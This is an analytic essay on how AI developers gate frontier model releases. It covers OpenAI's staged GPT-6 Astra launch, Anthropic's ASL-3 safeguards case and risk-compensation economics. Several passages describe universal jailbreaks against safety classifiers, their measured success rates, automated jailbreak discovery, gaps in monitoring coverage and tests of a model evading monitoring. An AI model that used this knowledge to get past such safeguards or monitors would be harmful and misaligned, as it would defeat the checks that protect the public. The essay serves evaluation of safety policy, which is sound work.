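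OpenAI answered that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules. It regards good behavior by the model as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. This defense is fair only if the evidence of good behavior is sound, and OpenAI later added that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. Monitoring also does not cover one of the interfaces that developers use and cannot automatically pause some requests made through another, and a harmful action may be over before the monitor reacts.

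OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Two days before launch, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the main restriction, along with a warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went first to a limited set of organizations in Daybreak, the company's program for vetted users. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to get access "in the coming days".

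OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to follow with Daybreak Blue, a tier of access with looser cyber restrictions for defensive work. In OpenAI's tests under the standard restrictions, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involve writing an attack to prove that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92 percent. On simulated attacks of the kind that security teams run against their own systems, the completion rate rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. Daybreak Blue users still get little help outside the tier's intended scope. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed 3.5 percent with Daybreak Blue.

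OpenAI soon extended Astra's use to "dots", always-on agents that it added to the system card on September 29. The card's change log up to that date lists no release of the strongest cyber functions to the general public.

Of the three, Astra is the best evidence that a developer would hold a model back. OpenAI stopped work that did not meet its requirements, to its own disadvantage, and delayed parts of the release while it strengthened the safeguards. But it had not published an earlier release date, so the length of the delay can't be measured, and only 27 days passed between the first warning and the launch. OpenAI has shown that it will wait some weeks for safeguards it expects to finish, but not that it would hold back a finished model for a year while rivals sold similar ones.

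### Comparing the three releases

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered the safeguards | An early decision to prepare, then better results on tasks related to biological weapons | Small gains over models already close to High in biology | Cyber tests in August 2026 |
| Was the threshold established? | No, only not ruled out | No, only not ruled out | Yes, in OpenAI's judgment, after 25 days of not being ruled out |
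| What the developer added | Classifiers for biological weapons and stronger protection of the weights | Refusal training, a two-stage monitor and account bans | Stricter development security, stronger refusals and monitoring for unauthorized actions |
| What it then permitted | General release | Public launch | Staged release, starting with selected organizations |
| What stayed restricted | Extended help with weapons, with some exemptions for vetted organizations | Help with weapons for everyone, and detailed help with risky biology, with a vetted-access program planned | Advanced cyber work, reserved for testers and then for vetted defenders |
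| Evidence that it would have withheld the model | The wording of its policy | The wording of its framework and an employee's statement | Halted work and a slower release |

The evidence in the last row is weakest for the developers that prepared best. A company whose safeguards are ready when its model is ready never has to choose between releasing the model and waiting for the safeguards, so it leaves no record of restraint. The commitments were meant to achieve this, so it would be unfair to hold the lack of a delay in 2025 against Anthropic. But until a company's safeguards are late, outsiders can't tell whether its rule would stop a release or whether the company would find a way around it.

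All three developers released a model while keeping some of its abilities from most users. OpenAI went furthest, with Astra. An ordinary customer and a vetted defender may use the same model, but usually only the defender can get it to produce a working attack. To that extent, OpenAI withheld the capability that triggered the rule, provided that the refusals and monitors stop people who are determined to get past them.

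## What safeguards must achieve before release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after judging its safeguards sufficient, but a developer can define "sufficient" in several ways. It can set an absolute limit on residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. It can limit marginal risk, the risk that the release adds to what other available models and tools already create. It can weigh the risk against the benefits of release. Or it can list measures and call the safeguards sufficient once it has installed them all.

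These standards can give different answers about the same model. Suppose a model could help novices make a biological weapon. Without safeguards, there would be a 4 in 1,000 chance each year that someone used it to kill 10 million people. Safeguards reduce that to 1 in 1,000. A rival already sells an equally capable model, and nine in ten of the attackers who would succeed with the new model would otherwise succeed with the rival's. The release therefore adds only about 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk. (All these figures are invented.)

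If the developer's limit is 1 in 2,000 a year, the model fails an absolute test and easily passes a marginal one. Suppose the model would also save 3,000 lives a year through medical research. The expected deaths are 10,000 a year if the developer counts all the risk from its model, but 1,000 if it counts only the risk that release adds, so the lives saved exceed the expected deaths only on the second count. A test that only requires a list of measures is the easiest to pass. The developer passes once it has switched on every measure, and would still pass if someone then found a jailbreak that returned the risk to 4 in 1,000.

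A reasonable case for the marginal standard is that holding back a model that adds almost no risk gives up its benefits and protects almost nobody. But two companies with equally dangerous models can each justify release by citing the other's, and the total risk stays high. If a developer compares its model with whatever is available today, each careless release by a rival also makes the test easier to pass. Comparing it with the tools available in a fixed year avoids this.

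### The standards in use

The safeguards that Anthropic activated for Claude Opus 4 had to meet one standard for deployment and another for security. The deployment standard, which Anthropic quoted in full in its activation report, required measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria:

1. Threat modeling: make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways in which an attacker could use the model to cause a catastrophe.
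2. Defense in depth: build several layers, so that each can catch attempts that get past the others.
3. Red-teaming: show that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm, relative to other available tools.
4. Rapid remediation: find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully increase that ability.
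5. Monitoring: state in advance what evidence would show that the risk is within the accepted range, and review it regularly.
6. Trusted users: decide who may use a version with reduced safeguards, and control that access in ways that give equivalent assurance.
7. Third-party environments: meet the same criteria when a partner company hosts the model.

Most of these criteria describe the quality of the safeguards. The red-teaming and remediation criteria come closest to specifying a level of risk, but they concern what an attacker could do with the model, not how likely an attack is. Anthropic also declined to set a pass mark for red teaming, arguing that the right one depends on how well it monitors the system and how quickly it can respond.

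Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that the company had met the standard, explains why the standard has no numbers. Nobody had established how likely AI was to help someone build such a weapon, so Anthropic saw no sound way to quantify the risk. It took "robust" to mean that it must identify the most likely paths to harm and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It acknowledged that a stricter reader might require protection against every path, or perfect protection against the main ones, but thought the burden of this would far outweigh the benefit.

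Anthropic was right to reject perfection as a standard. But a safeguard can be a significant obstacle and still leave a large risk, and Anthropic chose this reading of its rule when it had a model ready to release. It chose a stricter baseline, counting harm relative to a world in which attackers had only 2023 tools, so later releases by rivals did not make the standard easier to meet.

In the version of the same policy then in force, Anthropic also promised to reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels" if it could not install the required safeguards at once. The safeguards were in effect a proxy for acceptable risk, which Anthropic never quantified.

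Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that can help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as robust as its first ASL-3 safeguards. It recommends that all developers of such models make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard too, but does not guarantee it. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons, the recommended argument should also cover well-funded teams.

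Anthropic now uses the other standards as well. Its periodic Risk Reports must estimate the absolute risk that remains for each threat and explain whether the benefits justify it. The company may also argue that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide. The extra approval requirement is a useful check because a company under commercial pressure will find this kind of argument attractive.

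OpenAI states its rule as a level of risk: it will not deploy a High model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". When it introduced this framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, called the directions for misuse safeguards "fine" but objected that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The framework also has a marginal element, since OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) quoted this provision, and critics singled it out.

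Google DeepMind's current conditions, secure weights and acceptable residual risk, combine both kinds of standard.

| Rule | What the developer must show | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3, May 2025 | Robustness to persistent misuse, and strong protection of the weights against most attackers | Quality of safeguard |
| Anthropic, own plan, 2026 | Protections at least as robust as the first ASL-3 safeguards | Quality of safeguard |
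| Anthropic, advice to industry, 2026 | A strong argument that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely | Level of risk |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Level of risk |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Adequate security and acceptable residual risk | Both |

None of these rules attaches a number to the risk it allows.

### The argument for the ASL-3 safeguards

Biosecurity experts consulted by Anthropic advised that making one of these weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails and frequently has at least one bottleneck. Anthropic concluded that a novice would need to ask a model dozens of questions over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works on only one question would not help much, so the attacker would need one that works across the whole subject and still produces accurate, detailed answers. Anthropic calls this a "highly effective universal jailbreak".

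When Anthropic made its commitment, almost anyone could find and use universal jailbreaks. It therefore set out to make them rare and short-lived. Each measure has a different part in this:

- The real-time classifiers make a universal jailbreak harder to find.
- Offline monitoring, the slower check of finished conversations, can spot jailbreaks that the real-time classifiers missed, but cannot stop an answer that a user has already received.
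- The bug bounty pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, so that people who find one have a reason to report it. Outside firms also watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.
- Rapid response closes a reported gap, often within 1 to 10 days. Attacks that expose a deeper flaw may take weeks or months to fix.
- Vetted access gives legitimate researchers a way around the blocking, which also leaves fewer people with a reason to look for jailbreaks.

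Anthropic expected that, with all this in place, highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on one day in every 5 to 10, or less often. This was its closest approach to a numerical forecast of the safeguards' effectiveness. Even at that rate, a 60-day project would include 6 to 12 such days, and an attacker could ask dozens of questions in one of them. The protection therefore depends on the attacker needing help throughout the project. Anthropic thought this very likely, but conceded that someone might get a useful plan in a short time and carry it out without the model.

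Anthropic considered six other ways an attacker could get sustained help and judged them all unlikely: finding a private jailbreak, buying one, exploiting a vetted user's access, stealing the weights, using a copy that someone else had stolen, or disguising the project as a series of harmless questions. It did not estimate the chance that at least one would work, which could be much higher than the chance for any single route. If each route had a 5 percent chance of working and they were independent, the combined chance would be about 26 percent.

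Anthropic deliberately limited what the deployment measures cover. They do not aim to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions or to hide single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, and they exclude all dangers unrelated to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These exclusions follow from the threat model and keep the blocking narrow. But if novices need less help than Anthropic supposed, the exclusion of question-specific jailbreaks becomes a serious gap.

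### Security against theft

The security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and broad, untargeted attacks by states. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, as well as about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic justified excluding them by saying it expected the model not to meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

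Several of the controls are ordinary good practice. To get temporary access to the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Limits on outbound data are more unusual. Because the weights are so large, slowing the transfer gives defenders more time to catch a thief. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to copy out. Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary and did not yet claim that they would make undetected theft very difficult.

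The standard also excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic added this exclusion on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's revision log, the earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic describes the change as minor. It may have been a clarification, but it meant that the standard no longer covered some of the people best placed to steal the weights, shortly before Anthropic declared that it had met the standard.

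### Tests of the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, introduced the classifiers. They are named after a written "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited, clearly permissible and in between. The researchers trained the classifiers on model-generated conversations of each kind, then invited 405 red teamers to attack a guarded model. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, none found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the target questions.

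The results of a later public challenge were less one-sided. According to Anthropic's case for ASL-3, participants had to get a model guarded by an early version of the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Those four took at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. An automatic grader also told them how good each answer was, which is help a real attacker would lack. They needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback on the sixth question.

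The jailbreaks tended to make the answers worse. On seven of the eight questions, jailbroken answers scored lower for detail than answers from a model without safeguards, averaging 5.1 against 8.6 on one of them. Anthropic described the unguarded model's scores as "consistently much higher", but on the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly better, 4.8 against 4.4. It also acknowledged that participants usually moved on once an answer passed, so the gap partly reflects when they stopped trying.

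These results apply only indirectly to the system that Anthropic released. The challenge concerned chemical weapons, while the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 initially covered only biological ones. The released classifiers were also smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that they might be easier to defeat.

Anthropic therefore ran separate tests on a near-final version of the system. This version blocked 99.7 percent of about 10,000 examples, which Anthropic made by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 biology questions. It also blocked 98.3 percent of successful attacks collected from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1 percent for the version that the invited red teamers had attacked. High scores on known attacks are necessary but give little information about untried ones.

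Anthropic also tested whether a successful jailbreak would be useful to a novice. It divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. The first group had only internet search, the second had internet search and a model without safeguards, and the third had the model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The second group did significantly better than the other two, which performed about equally.

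The test was well chosen because it measured how much help got through, not just how many messages were blocked. But a trial with eight people in each group can easily miss a moderate effect. It also covered only one jailbreak, and Anthropic cautioned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be as unhelpful.

The evidence for rapid response came from about 16,000 prompts collected in the red-teaming study. Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of the earlier attacks and tested it on the later ones, whose success rate fell from 11 to 0.53 percent. Training took less than an hour, although deploying a new classifier could take days. The new classifier also blocked more prompts unnecessarily, and its false alarm rate on one set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

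### What failed attacks can show

Suppose 300 attackers each make one independent attempt on a safeguard and all of them fail. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.01. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the success rate is no more than about 1 percent. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer by dividing three by the number of failed attempts.

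A success rate of 1 percent would still allow about 100 successes in 10,000 attempts. The testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row to bring the upper bound on the success rate down to 1 in 10,000. Even that rate might not be low enough for a model with a very large number of users.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful. Red teamers read the same papers and try the same tricks. If the 300 attempts were ten methods tried 30 times each, the testers would have closer to ten independent results, and the upper bound would rise from 1 to about 26 percent. Attackers also learn from their failures, so the last attempt may have a better chance than the first.

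Universal jailbreaks make the assumption even weaker, because everybody can use one once it is published. In 10,000 attempts, the likely outcomes are then almost no successes or a great many, and an average of 100 describes neither. Anthropic's emphasis on quick detection and repair therefore makes sense. Testing before release cannot rule out a rare flaw, but a developer can limit how long people can use it.

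### Results since the first release

Early tests suggested that beating the classifiers takes days of skilled human work, but this has become less certain. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It met the goal in October, nearly three months early.

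Anthropic compared its automated system with participants in its bounties between April and September 2026. The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of the classifiers that guard its products against biological misuse. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

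Such a system helps a developer find flaws first, but if attackers can build something similar, human effort would no longer be much of an obstacle. An outsider would probably have a harder time, since the developer can ban accounts that keep probing its classifiers. The comparison is between attackers, so it does not show whether the newer classifiers are stronger than the old ones. Anthropic reported the results itself and has promised a fuller account. In the same document, it wrote that it could not assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

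A safeguard can also fail without a jailbreak. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had used its models with the biology classifiers' blocking turned off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that roughly 50,000 people had this access. A setting meant for internal use had disabled the blocking and the logging, so reviewing the conversations required going back to the raw transcripts. Many of the outside vendors that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers.

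The contractor episode weakens the case for ASL-3 more than a new jailbreak would, because the block rates, the 50 hours and the success of rapid response all describe classifiers that are switched on. The criteria on trusted users and monitoring were supposed to cover situations like this, but red teaming the public product could not have revealed the problem.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers malicious operations, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases are some evidence that its monitoring catches real misuse, but they don't show what share of attackers it detects.

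### Safety cases

Regulators in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long required safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, so a reviewer can see which claims the conclusion depends on. A list of safety measures, by contrast, may include a classifier without explaining why the classifier makes a catastrophe unlikely.

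A safety case for misuse safeguards has to establish who might attack and what help they would need, how hard that help is to get despite the safeguards, how quickly the developer would notice and respond, and how much risk is left. A mistake on any of these points can undermine the conclusion. For example, an excellent test of universal jailbreaks is of little use if an attacker needs only a few isolated answers.

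Anthropic's safeguards report for ASL-3 is a published example in all but name. It states the claim, describes the threat, presents evidence for each measure and acknowledges several weaknesses. Outsiders cannot check all of it, because Anthropic kept the supporting details internal for two of the seven criteria, threat modeling and third-party environments. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the threat models secret, since they could help an attacker, but the whole argument depends on them.

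Anthropic's current policy requires a "strong argument", which is in effect a safety case. This allows for safeguards nobody has yet invented, but someone has to decide whether the argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about this and would prefer outside bodies to judge, but for now its own executives usually do. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model capable of automating AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic should at least be trying very hard to do what it says everyone should have to do, and doubted that the framework would bring this about.

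In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A month earlier, it had written about strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training, partly in response to the Hugging Face incident. A safety case at this stage could prevent harm that a check before release would catch too late. But it would be harder to write, because the developer would have to predict the model's capabilities and could not yet test safeguards on the finished version.

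Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Mathur's summary in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they found the risk unacceptable. Regulators would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which the companies have so far decided for themselves.

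## Risk compensation: meaning, evidence and a simple model

A safeguard that meets one of these standards makes a given model less dangerous. It may also make the developer willing to release a more capable model, or the same model more widely. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because something has become safer. The added risk can offset some, all or more than all of the gain in safety.

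Suppose engineers expect a better brake to prevent 100 deaths a year. If drivers respond by following other cars more closely, and this kills 30 people a year, the offset is 30 percent and the brake still saves 70 lives. If the closer driving kills 100 people, the offset is complete. If it kills 130, the roads are more dangerous than they were with the old brake.

People clearly respond to danger. In a well-known thought experiment, the government bans seat belts and fits every steering wheel with a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. Almost everyone would drive more carefully. The dispute is about how much people respond to the safety measures that governments and companies actually introduce.

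### Related ideas

In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a much stronger theory, risk homeostasis. He argued that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behavior until they return to it. If he was right, people eventually offset the entire benefit of a safety device unless it also changes their target. Risk compensation in the ordinary sense does not predict a complete offset.

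O'Neill and Williams, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, replied to an overview in which Wilde had treated the two terms as synonyms. They called both ideas mere hypotheses and pointed to a large body of evidence against the studies said to support them. That is a strong objection to the claim that people return to a fixed level of risk, but people could still offset part of a safety gain.

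Moral hazard arises when someone else bears part of the loss from a person's risks. A driver with full insurance may park carelessly because the insurer will pay for a stolen car. Insurance shifts the loss to the insurer without making theft less likely, whereas a seat belt reduces the harm itself. Moral hazard and risk compensation can occur together. A driver who speeds up because of a seat belt also endangers pedestrians, whom the belt doesn't protect. A literature review by the Flemish road-safety center Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) discusses all three ideas alongside the broader concept of behavioral adaptation.

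Crowding out happens when one party does less safety work because another has done more. If outside researchers publish a good method for blocking jailbreaks, an AI company may cut its own safety team and release the same model as before. Some of the safety gain is then lost, even though the model is no more capable. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a related problem, in which one company creates a general-purpose AI system and specialists adapt it to particular uses. A weak safety standard that binds only the specialists can backfire, possibly because the creator leaves more of the safety work to them. Appropriate standards for both parties improve safety and performance.

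### Peltzman's study of car safety

Risk compensation is also called the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, these included a seat belt for each occupant, padding on the instrument panel, dual brakes, a windshield that resists penetration and a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices, so they should have been preventing about one death in six.

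Peltzman tested this in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He estimated statistically what the death rate would have been without the regulations, holding other influences constant, and compared this with the actual rate. The result he put forward most confidently was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

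Peltzman's data over time, in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), also suggested that some people had gained at the expense of others. Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians did, and nonfatal accidents increased. This pattern is expected if drivers feel better protected and take more risks, because the safety devices do nothing for pedestrians. Peltzman argued that regulation had probably reduced the real loss from an accident, and that drivers had responded to this. Their response need not be foolish, since a driver who gives up some of the added safety can get to work sooner.

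The statistics drew heavy criticism. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), a journal exchange between the two, H. C. Joksch objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors. When Joksch reconstructed the equations for changes over time, he found them unstable and therefore useless for predictions such as Peltzman's estimate of deaths without regulation. Peltzman's comparisons between places also gave different results for important factors.

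Another critique, *Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, reworked the model to distinguish deaths involving cars from those involving motorcycles, and removed indirect measures that it described as distorting. The new results supported the view that regulation had reduced deaths. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, examined 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. Cars that met the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians. Peltzman's theory predicts more collisions with pedestrians, so the pedestrian result counts against it more directly than the reduction in occupant deaths does.

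In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt* (2016), Peltzman called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He also denied ever opposing the wearing of seat belts. He maintained that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response in particular cases. This is true of many economists but not of O'Neill and Williams.

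### The measured size of the offset

Later road safety studies have found anything from no detectable offset to a nearly complete one. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984), Crandall and Graham found some offsetting, but the protection from safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. By contrast, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering found in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006) that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. They also noted that most earlier tests had found some offsetting behavior.

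Risk compensation is harder to measure because people choose whether to protect themselves. If drivers are more likely to buckle up on dangerous roads, deaths and seat belt use can rise together even if belts don't cause reckless driving. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, addressed this problem by studying the changes in belt use that seat belt laws produced. They could isolate these changes because nearly every US state adopted such a law between 1984 and 1997, but at different times.

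Cohen and Einav found that higher belt use significantly reduced deaths among car occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They also reproduced some earlier findings of risk compensation, but these disappeared once they accounted for drivers choosing whether to wear a belt. By their estimate, raising national belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 the federal government expected.

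Racing provides a cleaner test for a different group of drivers. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the American stock car series, using data from 1972 to 1993. The cars are similar, the drivers are all highly skilled, safety equipment is compulsory and races mostly take place in dry weather (Building Speed, *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect*, 2015). According to The New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*, drivers of safer cars drove more recklessly and had more accidents, but their chance of injury still fell. Reckless driving therefore offset only part of the safety gain, at least for the drivers.

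*Risk Compensation* reports a similar pattern, but only in men, among 587 cyclists filmed in a controlled trial that promoted bicycle helmets. Men averaged 19.2 kilometers per hour with a helmet and 16.8 without, while women rode at about 16 either way. The researchers thought the men's extra speed was unlikely to cancel out the helmets' protection.

In public health, the evidence for compensation is weaker still. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some people feared that face masks would make the public careless about other precautions. Behaviour Change by Design (2020), a Cambridge research group, summarized a review that its members and a colleague had written on this and similar worries. The reviewers could not discern any compensation across the population in response to preventive HIV drugs or the HPV vaccine, which critics had argued would lead to more unprotected sex. They suggested that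 belief in risk compensation might do more harm than the behavior itself, by discouraging governments from adopting measures that work.

*Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) reviews why estimates of how much seat belts reduce deaths differ so widely. Crash tests and studies of police accident reports put the reduction at 40 to 60 percent. Studies of whole states, which include drivers who never crashed, put it at about 10 percent. The paper attributes the gap to two biases in the higher figures. Crash tests and accident reports miss any change in how people drive before a crash, and cautious people are more likely both to wear a belt and to avoid a serious accident.

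Risk compensation does not explain the whole gap. Part of it comes from the difference between cautious and careless people, which would exist even if nobody changed their driving. Part probably also comes from comparing different quantities, although Maheshri and Winston doubt that this explains the contrast. Cohen and Einav, for instance, found that a 1 percent rise in belt use cut occupant deaths by about 0.13 percent. If belts reduced a wearer's risk by 45 percent, half of all occupants wore them and nobody drove differently, the same rise would cut deaths by only about 0.29 percent. On that comparison, the measured effect is a little under half of what the engineering figure implies, a much smaller gap than the one between 10 and 45 percent.

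The usual offset for road safety measures therefore seems to be partial, but no single percentage applies to all measures. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarizes Hedlund's review from 2000, which named four influences on the offset: how visible the measure is, how much people think it helps, whether they have a motive to change their behavior and how much control they have over the situation. A racing driver knows about the safety equipment, badly wants to win and controls the car's speed, while a commuter may not even know that the steering column absorbs energy. An AI developer that has built its own safeguards and wants to sell its model is more like the racing driver.

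### Trammell's model

The economist Philip Trammell worked out when compensation should be partial, complete or more than complete. He used catastrophic risk from AI as his running example, though his model applies to any technology whose benefits come with some chance of disaster. It has four quantities:

- S is the amount of safety work. People outside the company do this work, and the company takes it as given.
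- C is capability, which covers both how powerful the deployed system is and how widely the company deploys it. Trammell measures it by the value it brings the company if all goes well.
- P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Trammell sets P = exp(−C/S), so P is 1 when C is zero, falls as C rises and rises with S for any given C above zero.
- k is the value of life without the technology, relative to a catastrophe, which counts as zero. If k is positive, the company would rather have no AI than a catastrophe.

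Trammell has the company choose C after the safety work is done, which gives it the most room to respond. If the company chose C first, more safety work could only help. He also leaves out safety work by the company itself, so that crowding out cannot affect the result.

If the company avoids catastrophe, it gets C + k. It therefore chooses C to maximize

exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

The derivative of this expression with respect to C is

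exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S].

The exponential is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. The company gains by deploying more while C + k is less than S, and loses by deploying more beyond that point. The best choice is therefore C = S − k if S is greater than k. If S is k or less, any deployment makes the company worse off, so it chooses C = 0.

Substituting the best choice into the formula for P gives

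P = exp(−(S − k)/S) = exp(−1 + k/S).

When k is positive, k/S shrinks as S grows, so more safety work lowers P and makes a catastrophe more likely. When k is zero, P stays at about 0.37 because extra risk-taking exactly offsets the safety work. Safety work raises P only when k is negative, meaning that the company considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe.

Suppose k = 1. When S is 2, the company chooses C = 1 and P is 0.61, so the chance of catastrophe is 39 percent. If S doubles to 4 and C stays at 1, P rises to 0.78 and the chance of catastrophe falls to 22 percent. But the company now prefers C = 3, which lowers P to 0.47 and raises the chance of catastrophe to 53 percent. The offset, measured as in the earlier brake example, is about 178 percent.

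The company accepts the greater danger because its own expected value rises from 1.21 to 1.89. People with more to lose may disagree. If the public's value for k is 10, its expected value falls from 6.67 to 6.14, and it would prefer no deployment, which it values at 10.

The company's best choice is the level of C at which a small increase raises its payoff by the same proportion as it lowers P. Per unit of C, these proportions are 1/(C + k) and 1/S. Doubling S halves the second, so C + k must double to make them equal again. If k is positive, C must more than double, because k stays the same. In the example, C triples.

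Trammell also describes safety work as a cut in the price of capability, because twice as much safety work lets the company deploy twice as much capability at the same risk. Shoppers usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper, and they may buy less of its substitutes. In this analogy, the company buys capability and survival, and the name "safety work" makes it easy to miss that capability is what got cheaper.

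One reader objected to this simplified formula for P, saying that some uses of AI surely carry no risk of catastrophe. Trammell answered that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is still perfectly safe. He also showed that the result can hold even if P does not fall steeply from that point. With P = 1 − C²/S and k = 0, a company still responds to safety work by raising C just enough to keep P constant, in this case at two-thirds.

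Mistakes about risk can make things worse. Suppose the company in the first example acts as though people had done twice as much safety work as they have. When S is 2, it chooses C = 3 instead of 1, and P falls from 0.61 to 0.22. Another reader concluded that if a safety measure achieves much less than it seems to, it is worth telling people.

### A limit on capability

The version above assumes that the company can always gain by deploying more. In practice, those gains run out because more powerful systems cost more and demand is limited. Trammell therefore adds an upper limit on C. The company follows the same rule until it reaches that limit, after which more deployment no longer offsets further safety work.

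The table shows the results for k = 1, without a limit and with a limit of 3.

| S | C without a limit | P without a limit | C with a limit of 3 | P with a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

With the limit, safety work first lowers P, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and then raises it. At S = 6, P is back to its value at S = 2, and for larger S it is higher than that value.

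Aviation probably followed this course. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early improvements made flying attractive enough for many people to take the risk. Once planes were widely used, further improvements made each flight much safer, because pilots had little to gain by flying recklessly.

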